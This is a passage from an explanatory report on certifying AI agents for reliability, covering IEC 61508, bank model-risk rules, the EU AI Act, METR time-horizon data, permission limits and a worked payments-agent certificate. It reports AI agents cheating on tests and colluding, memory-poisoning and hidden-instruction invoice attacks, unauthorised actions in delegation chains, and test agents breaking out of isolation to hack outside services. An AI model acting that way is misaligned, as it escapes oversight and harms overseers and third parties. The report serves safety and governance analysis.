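| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The strictest hourly band in IEC 61508 ends at aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. In aviation the limit depends on how severe a failure would be, whereas an engineer using IEC 61508 can base it on how much protection a plant still needs. Suppose a chemical company will accept one explosion in 20,000 years, and pressure in a tank reaches a dangerous level once in 10 years. The shut-off system may then fail on at most 1 in 2,000 of those occasions, which requires SIL 3. If the company adds a relief valve that independently prevents nine explosions in ten, the shut-off system may fail on up to 1 in 200, and SIL 2 is enough.

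As in aviation, the numbers apply directly only to random hardware failures. For software, the standard recommends development and testing methods that become stricter at each level. At SIL 2 and above, it advises against using AI to correct faults. This advice reflects a preference for behaviour that engineers can specify in advance, though it is narrower than a ban on machine learning.

A company can still let a learned system run the plant if a separate, simple shut-off system limits the damage, as the $50 cap does at the refund desk. This works only when engineers can define the dangerous state, such as excessive pressure. They can't write an equally simple check for bad legal advice in a contract.

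### Model risk management in banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to predict which borrowers will default. US supervisors published the main guidance on controlling these models, SR 11-7, in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

A bank that follows the guidance keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand the risk of each one and of all of them together. For example, several models might rely on the same faulty data and fail at once. The bank then decides how much scrutiny each model needs based on its purpose and how much money depends on it. A model that sets the terms of every mortgage gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts branch visits.

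Validation normally comes before first use and has three parts. For a credit model, reviewers first examine the design, including the choice of data and assumptions. They then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of 10,000 borrowers would default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would rarely exceed 230 by chance, so 290 would be strong evidence of a problem. But many borrowers default together in a recession, so a sound model could miss by that much. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The third part is continued monitoring, because customers and markets change.

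The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. If a reviewer without that standing found the flaw in the credit model, the bank might use the model anyway.

The 2026 version is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. The timing can now vary with the model. A bank that urgently needs a model may start using it before validation is complete, provided the bank considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Banks also have to validate vendors' products, even if the vendor won't reveal its code or data. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it,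 but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should use its general risk management to decide what controls such systems need. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use them. So the guidance covers a conventional formula that predicts defaults but not an AI agent that issues refunds to customers, even though the agent is harder to validate.

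### The EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to general-purpose models. A separate part of the Act regulates AI systems by use, whatever their size. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products is also high-risk. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the list.

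The European Commission's *Article 15* page contains the requirement closest to a reliability standard. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance by having a backup. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

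The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy. If a provider stated that its CV-sorting software agrees with expert recruiters 80% of the time, the article alone wouldn't settle whether that level is appropriate. It requires the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

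Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the article doesn't require a provider to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a system could meet the design requirements even if an inattentive reviewer missed most of its mistakes.

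### Who checks compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page specifies who performs the assessment.

| Use | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or official specifications; otherwise an outside assessor |
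| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections | The provider |
| Products such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |

For most of the listed uses, then, providers must assess their own systems, and no outsider has to test them. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules, lists three checks. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documents to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match those documents.

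Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, also look mainly at process. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, they examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, then supervise the quality system afterwards. When police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

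A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The FDA's plans for medical devices work similarly. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses if self-assessment proves inadequate and there are enough assessors.

Separate sectoral rules govern cars and aircraft. Lawmakers have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write those rules, so EASA's proposal follows the Act's structure.

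### The revised timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a week before that date an amendment postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
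| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Under the amendment, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product-specific law already gives equal protection.

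Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has placed even one unit on the market by then, it can keep selling others of the same type under the exemption. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would need one. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a flaw if the repair would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

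### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria an engineer can check. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

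The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers how organisations should set up and maintain a quality management system for the AI systems they provide, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286 gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on October 14. The other standards were still in development in October, so providers had no official standard for how accurate or robust a system must be.

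The delay affects biometric systems most directly. If the remaining standards aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't issued specifications of its own, every new biometric system will need an outside assessor. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools will still assess their own systems, but with less guidance on what to assess.

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The Act leaves so much to the standards that whoever writes the one on accuracy may in practice decide how often a high-risk system can be wrong.

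### Whether careful development predicts reliability

Aviation provides the strongest support for process evidence. Airliners have depended on complex software for decades, and coding errors in certified software have very rarely contributed to fatal accidents. The certification process plausibly contributes to this record, because tracing code to requirements can expose a missing function, and independent review can find a fault that occurs too rarely for tests to trigger.

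DO-178C's contribution to airliner safety is hard to separate from that of backup systems, trained pilots and manufacturers' long experience. In 2003 Andy German, of the British defence company QinetiQ, described static analysis of software for a military transport aircraft, in which tools and analysts examined the code without running it. They found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. This counts against the idea that a higher level reliably means fewer faults, but the evidence is limited because many anomalies are harmless and Level A has only two more objectives than Level B.

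A good development process also can't make up for a wrong requirement. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming pilots would respond quickly. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each of two flights repeatedly activated the software, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The severity rating and the design that followed from it were at fault. The software did what its requirements specified, so testing the code more thoroughly against them would not have prevented the crashes.

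Banks have had similar trouble. In January 2012, with SR 11-7 in force, reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio that went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's inquiry found that a spreadsheet in the model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the model's measure of volatility. The reviewers missed the error, which they could have exposed by recalculating a few figures by hand.

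Learned software further weakens the link between process and reliability, because the same process can produce systems that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained several versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The versions performed similarly on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. An auditor who examined only the data and the training procedure could not have told the better versions from the worse ones.

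This favours EASA's approach of combining process evidence with tests of the finished model across a stated range of conditions. Process evidence can still reveal what the tests left out, such as a type of camera missing from the data, and identify who must act when performance falls.

Relying mainly on process is harder to justify for many of the EU's high-risk uses than for aircraft, because the error rates that matter in those uses are high enough to measure. A company can test a CV-sorting tool on thousands of past applications and have recruiters check the results, so it could demonstrate an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% before selling the tool. A single limit in the law would fit badly, because tolerable error rates differ between hiring and exam marking, and overall accuracy can hide discrimination against a small group. The unfinished standards could still set separate limits for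 each use and each group.

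## Whether AI agents can be certified for reliability

A company can test CV-sorting software on thousands of old applications because next month's will look much the same. An AI agent with a web browser, an email account and access to company files may get a new kind of task every day. It also chooses its own steps, so it can use different websites and tools each time it attempts the same task.

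### Why the intended use is hard to fix

The retinopathy software IDx-DR examines photographs from one model of camera. Suppose a firm instead wants to certify an agent for "administrative work in the finance department", which might include both renaming files and moving money between accounts. If most of the test cases involved renaming files, an error-free record would be weak evidence that the agent handles transfers reliably. The description would also still fit if somebody later connected the agent to a new payment service, although the agent could then do far more damage.

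An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody changes the model. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent running for months depends on what it has stored, including its task list, its credentials and the effects of its earlier actions. They cite research in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory just by sending it queries, and the entries later influenced what it did. They want operators to record where each stored item came from, what authority it carries, whether the agent may act on it and whether anyone can restore it.

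A firm can respond by narrowing the agent's task, as at the refund desk, or by limiting what the agent can do on any task.

### How errors add up over long tasks

If an agent has to succeed at all *n* steps of a task and succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
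| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 100-step tasks 99.9% of the time, an agent would need to get about 99.999% of its steps right.

This calculation understates the reliability of agents that correct themselves. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, notices 90% of its errors and can redo those steps. Only about 0.1% of steps then end in an uncorrected error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Redoing a step works for a failed search or a program that won't run, but not for a payment that has already left the bank.

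The calculation is also misleading when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy, with errors on 0.1% of steps, and the tenth is hard, with errors on 9.1%. The average is still 1% per step, but the agent completes 81% of 100-step tasks, because about nine in ten errors occur on the hard tasks and one error is enough to fail a task.

Other kinds of dependence between steps increase the damage. If an agent picks the wrong customer at step 3, it may carry out the next 97 steps correctly on the wrong account. The formula counts this as one failed task, but the firm has 97 actions to undo.

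For these reasons, a firm should measure how often an agent completes whole tasks rather than multiply success rates for single steps. But agents in real use often work through long sessions of many tasks, and a completion rate for single tasks doesn't show how errors build up over a session. The Princeton University researchers list this build-up as an open research problem.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

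METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents' success on whole tasks of different lengths. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and the time they take measures the difficulty. METR then fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from this time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

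For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also got access to models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the report's estimates.

| Best models in early 2026 | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Public | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| Internal | At least 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours |

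For the public models, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the task length to an eighth. Metavert notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap is not closing.

Both success rates are far below what an unattended agent would need, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Faulty tasks would also matter more, because if a setup mistake made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 99%.

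Extending METR's curve gives a rough idea of how far agents are from high reliability. A logistic curve through the two public figures puts 99% success at tasks of about 44 seconds and 99.9% at tasks of about 1.4 seconds. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the others do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot. If the whole curve kept moving at that rate from March 2026, agents would complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time after about two years, 99.9% of the time after about four, and 99.999% of the time after about seven. Each tenfold cut in failures would take another 20 months, which fits Rabanser and colleagues' expectation that each cut will be as hard as the one before.

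Those dates are a poor basis for planning because the curve itself is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a steady relationship between human time and difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a firm may gain little reliability by giving an agent three-minute tasks instead of half-hour ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times barely changed the doubling time, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those times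 were systematically off.

METR's most useful finding for certification may be that, of the tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a mediocre average may therefore be dependable on some kinds of work, and a firm that can identify that work in advance could seek a certificate for it alone. The firm would need many more runs than METR's usual six per task, since an agent with an 80% chance of success succeeds in all six about a quarter of the time.

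### Whether any agent reaches 99.9%

The Princeton University researchers wrote in March 2026 that no current agent came close to the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability they expect critical infrastructure to need. They thought it implausible that agents would reach that level within a few years without research aimed specifically at reliability.

Evidence from newer models mostly supports them, at least for open-ended work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

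These results are far below what the benchmark would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the company data with horizons projected from models' capability scores. His ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while METR estimated 90 minutes for the weaker public models of early 2026. These ratios are a commentator's own estimates, and he discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But METR also expects lower scores on ordinary work, which is messier than its test tasks and harder to grade. It found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

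METR's own newer tests show the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor of the Princeton group said he wasn't surprised.

All of these tasks are hard, and designing an evaluation is very different from running a pumping station. An agent might already be far more reliable at a routine job. But demonstrating even 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and none of these studies attempted anything close to that on one narrow job.

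Some apparent successes also turn out to be cheating. On METR tasks that take people more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert. If a similar share of an agent's passes were illegitimate, a measured success rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 67%.

### When agents work together

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. Pan and colleagues cite research on how interaction can lead agents to conform to one another or coordinate in ways that resemble collusion. If one agent cheats and gets away with it, others might copy the cheat and keep using it on new tasks.

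A supervisor that rejects bad work might not prevent this if the other agents can still see that work, so a firm might also have to hide rejected attempts from them.

If one cheat can spread through a network, 100 agents in that network don't provide 100 independent trials. A firm that wants to certify a team therefore has to test many separate teams rather than add up the records of individual agents.

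The Princeton University researchers warn that honest mistakes can also spread between agents. The next agent may accept a wrong output as a premise, which makes the source of a failure hard to trace. Pan and colleagues cite experiments on hierarchies in which a central agent delegates work to other agents, which delegate it further. In some of these, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. In those cases, a test that counted only completed tasks would have favoured the longer, more dangerous chains.

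Extra agents also can't supply information that none of them has. Pan and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, without new information from outside, a chain of agents can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. A second agent that rereads the same invoice may notice a mistake, but it can't tell whether the goods arrived unless it has access to the warehouse's delivery records.

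### Stoica's case for continuous assessment

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks regulators rely too much on testing before release. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that a complete test would have to anticipate every harmful task someone might give an AI system, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. He considers this practically impossible, since an agent may later use a tool that didn't exist when it was certified.

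Stoica proposes an "AI Safety Management System", in which independent assessors continuously examine how AI systems behave in real use. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly would get some legal protection. Conduct that is illegal for a person would be illegal for an AI system, and regulation would go no further. He would keep testing and certification before release as a baseline.

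Stoica is also co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, so he has a commercial interest in assessment based on real use. Waymo's experience with school buses still supports the argument, because the problem became known only after its cars were in service.

His comparison with people is less convincing. He says society regulates driving, medicine and critical infrastructure through basic qualifications and rules about outcomes. But people generally need a licence before they drive or treat patients, even if they have done nothing wrong, so the law does restrict them in advance because of what they might do.

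Continuous assessment also finds many failures only after they have caused harm. Audits of random cases can take months to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000. That delay is acceptable for an agent that sorts email, but a single failure may be too many for one that can transfer a company's savings, so the damage it can do must be limited in the meantime.

Stoica's point about new tools rules out a certificate that covers everything an agent might do. It is a much weaker objection to a certificate limited to a fixed list of tools, because an agent can't use a tool that its operator hasn't connected. If the operator adds a tool, the certificate no longer applies until someone tests the new combination.

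### Certifying permissions

A certificate could instead guarantee limits on the agent's power without specifying its task. It might state that the agent can spend at most $500 a day, whether it is booking hotels or buying paper. Ordinary software can enforce this limit, as it does the $50 cap at the refund desk. Engineers can verify that software, and the limit holds however badly the model behaves.

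Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". They want the restrictions built into its permissions and separate checks that it can't waive. Training a model to stay within a spending limit is useful, but it doesn't replace a payment system that blocks payments above the limit. The agent also has to be unable to tamper with the software that enforces the limit, since agents have broken out of test environments with weakened safeguards.

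Spending limits work best when they apply to totals. With only a $500 limit per payment, an agent could lose $50,000 in a hundred payments.

Being able to undo an agent's actions limits how long the damage lasts. A firm can keep old versions of every file an agent edits, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. The Princeton University researchers consider ways to undo actions especially important where no person checks an agent's work first. Undoing an action helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so the length of the hold should depend on how often people check.

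A firm can require a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions before the agent takes them. The firm has to require approval sparingly, because a person who gets 400 requests a day is likely to stop reading them.

Autonomy levels combine these arrangements into a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | A travel agent at this level |
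|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Searches for flights when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans the trip together with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans the trip and asks about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Does everything but asks before paying |
| 5 | Observer | Books the trip while the user watches and can stop it |

They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The scale that Hsu and colleagues devised for banks differs by pairing autonomy with the kind of action. This pairing is useful because a level 5 agent that suggests restaurants needs far less evidence of reliability than a level 4 agent that wires money.

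Permissions are weakest as a safeguard when one tool can do almost anything. A web browser counts as a single tool, but an agent could use it to buy shares, delete an account or publish a customer's address. Permissions that seem reasonable separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer files and send emails can leak the files. And an agent with no permissions can still give bad medical advice. A certificate based on permissions therefore suits agents that can do harm mainly through a channel that software can measure and block, such as payments.

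### What existing schemes test

NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It has also published a draft called TEVV-Athlon, which Pan and colleagues describe as a four-stage method in which an evaluator states the objectives, builds tests for the setting, takes measurements and then questions the evidence. The method helps a firm design a test, but the firm must still decide what score is good enough. The Princeton University researchers want NIST to set reliability requirements for particular settings, much as safety integrity levels set requirements for industrial equipment based on the consequences of failure.

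Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to a permission-based approach. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also covers testing, monitoring and what users need to know. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can deploy agents without following it.

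Private certificates already exist. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets an auditor certify how an organisation manages AI, but the auditor doesn't measure how often any particular agent fails. AIUC-1, a standard from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies more directly to agents. Its reliability requirements include outside tests for false answers and unsafe use of tools, and it also has security and privacy requirements. Repeated testing suits products that change often, but a customer still has to ask whether the tested agent had the same tools and permissions as the one it plans to run.

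The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance, and insurers have good reason to want honest tests because they pay for the failures that tests miss. In 2025 Armilla, another start-up, introduced cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly, provided through insurers at Lloyd's of London. In one example, a policy could pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy protects the buyer if the tool's performance declines, but it doesn't establish that 95% was good enough for the job.

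Insurers can price car accidents because they have decades of records and most crashes are separate events. They have few records of agents' failures, and a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of losses on the same day. In late 2025, several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies. If a firm can't buy insurance for an agent, this shows that insurers are uncertain about the risk, but the agent may still be reliable.

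### A certificate for a payments agent

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to pay its suppliers. About 100 invoices arrive each working day, averaging $150 each. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, then schedules the payment. A certificate could combine limits on the agent's permissions with a claim about its error rate.

| Subject | Term | How the assessor checks it |
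|---|---|---|
| Payees | Approved suppliers only; the agent can't change the list or any bank details | Attempts to pay others |
| Amounts | At most $2,000 per supplier per week and $20,000 a day in total | Attempts to exceed both limits |
| Delay | Payments leave after one working day, and a clerk can cancel them until then | Trial cancellations |
| Approval | A clerk approves anything above the limits and the first payment to each supplier | Wrong requests inserted among real ones |
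| Records | The agent can read orders and delivery records but can't edit them | Inspection of its access rights |
| Errors | Fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000, at 95% confidence | 2,995 trials with no failures |

The weekly limit applies to each supplier because a limit per payment would be easy to evade. A dishonest supplier could split a $6,000 bill into four $1,500 invoices.

The wholesaler can collect the trials in about six weeks by having the agent prepare every payment while clerks continue to make the real ones. When the agent and a clerk disagree, a second clerk decides which was right. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong supplier, is for the wrong amount, duplicates another payment, or covers goods that never arrived.

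An assessor can learn little about fraud from six weeks of mostly honest invoices, so the assessor also submits false ones. Some contain hidden instructions to pay at once, and others come from companies with names like those of real suppliers. Such attacks have no natural rate, so the certificate should report how many of each kind fooled the agent. It should separately report how many led to payments that the payment software's limits should have blocked, and that number must be zero.

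At the certified error rate, the agent would make at most 25 wrong payments among the 25,000 invoices it handles in a year, totaling $3,750 if they were of average size. The limits cap the loss if the tests were misleading and the agent fails completely. If a clerk checks all payments against orders every Friday and catches every wrong one, the agent can misdirect at most $100,000 between checks. All of it would go to existing suppliers, who might return it. The wholesaler doesn't need to know anything about the model to decide whether it could survive that loss. If it couldn't, it should lower the daily limit or check more often.

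When the vendor updates the model, the evidence on errors no longer applies, but the payment software still enforces its limits. The wholesaler can let the agent keep preparing payments for clerks to approve until it completes a new set of trials.

After release, clerks audit 100 random payments a week. The certificate could require them to go back to approving every payment if they find three or more wrong ones in any batch of 500 audited payments. An agent that errs once in 1,000 payments would trigger this by chance in about 1.4% of batches. If its error rate rose to 1 in 100, the first full batch after the change would trigger it about 88% of the time.

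The certificate needs to state separately that it assumes the orders are correct. The agent checks invoices against orders, so a wrong order leads to a wrong payment that passes every check. If the wholesaler later has a second agent place the orders, especially one built on the same model, the assessor has to test the two together.

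## Whether reliability gating would prevent catastrophes

The payments agent's certificate limits the wholesaler's loss to about $100,000. Under California's law, a catastrophe could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Harm on that scale could come from an accident, an attacker, an unreleased model, or a model with aims its makers didn't intend. A use certificate, which covers one stated job, is much better suited to preventing accidents than to preventing harm from the other three sources.

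### Accidents in critical uses

A power company that wants an agent to switch lines on its grid is close to an ideal applicant. The job is bounded, the company logs every switching decision, and engineers know which states of the grid are dangerous. The agent might have to show 99.999% reliability, the top of the Princeton group's range for critical infrastructure, which would take 300,000 trials without a failure. At 1,000 decisions a day, it could collect them in about ten months by shadowing human operators.

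An agent that barely met this standard would make a wrong decision about once every 100 days. If a simple interlock independently blocked all but one in 10,000 wrong decisions, a wrong decision would reach the grid about once every 2,700 years.

Certificates protect less well against many agents failing together. Suppose ten power companies each have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 10³⁰. If all ten run on one model and the vendor ships a faulty update overnight, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. A regulator that reviews one application at a time would miss this risk. To reduce it, regulators could require the companies to install updates on different days, or limit how many of them rely on the same model.

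### A small failure rate across a billion requests

A certificate usually limits a failure rate, but harm also depends on how much people use the system. The table shows how often dangerous failures would occur at different levels of use if a model had one per million requests.

| Service | Requests | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| One refund desk | 10,000 a month | One every 8 years |
| A large bank's agents | 1 million a day | 1 a day |
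| A worldwide assistant | 1 billion a day | 1,000 a day |

Most of those failures would do limited damage. But if one in a million of them led to a catastrophe, the worldwide assistant would cause one about every three years. Keeping catastrophes below one a decade would require a rate of less than about 1 in 3.65 trillion requests. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 11 trillion requests without a catastrophe, which is 30 years of the assistant's entire traffic.

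Individual certificates don't limit the total number of dangerous failures either. If 100,000 firms ran refund desks of this size on the same model, they would have about 1,000 such failures a month between them, although each firm would see one every eight years. California's DMV can cap a robotaxi company's fleet, and an AI regulator could cap a model's total use in the same way. The regulator would need usage figures from the vendor, because no single customer knows the total.

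Large scale makes failures easier to find. If an assistant handles a billion requests a day and the vendor first sends 1% of them to a new model, a one-in-a-million failure should occur about ten times on the first day. A gradual release therefore works well for failures that somebody will notice and that do little harm individually, but it doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

### Deliberate misuse

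People who plan an attack don't apply for a certificate, but they might use a product that somebody else has certified for honest work. The tests behind that certificate may do little to measure the risk of such misuse. The Princeton metrics, for instance, leave out deliberate attacks.

A more reliable agent may even be more useful to an attacker. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. Developers who make an agent more consistent to pass a reliability gate would probably make it more consistent for attackers as well as legitimate users.

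A regulator could instead require the safeguards to be reliable, but the usual reliability statistics are valid only if cases arrive at random. If a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests in a test, an attacker who finds one that gets through can reuse or share it, and the filter may then fail almost every time. The same problem arises with safes, which testing laboratories rate by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to break in. A certificate for an AI safeguard could similarly state how much skilled effort the safeguard withstood.

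The main protection against misuse at present is controlling who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in those fields. This gate depends on the user's identity rather than the model's reliability.

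Someone also has to discover that a model needs such treatment. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model, with suitable tools, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them by itself. That put Astra in the "Critical" category and brought stronger safeguards. Someone testing how reliably Astra handles refunds would have had no reason to look for this ability, so capability thresholds are the better tool here.

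### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure those abilities fully. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four other services. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they were trying to cheat on the test.

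No use certificate could have prevented this, because the agents weren't working for a customer. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's capability thresholds didn't prevent the July breakout either. The *Preparedness Framework* requires development safeguards only for models at the Critical level, and Astra, the first model to reach that level, wasn't involved. A threshold for development controls has to be low enough to cover models that can already break out, and this one was too high.

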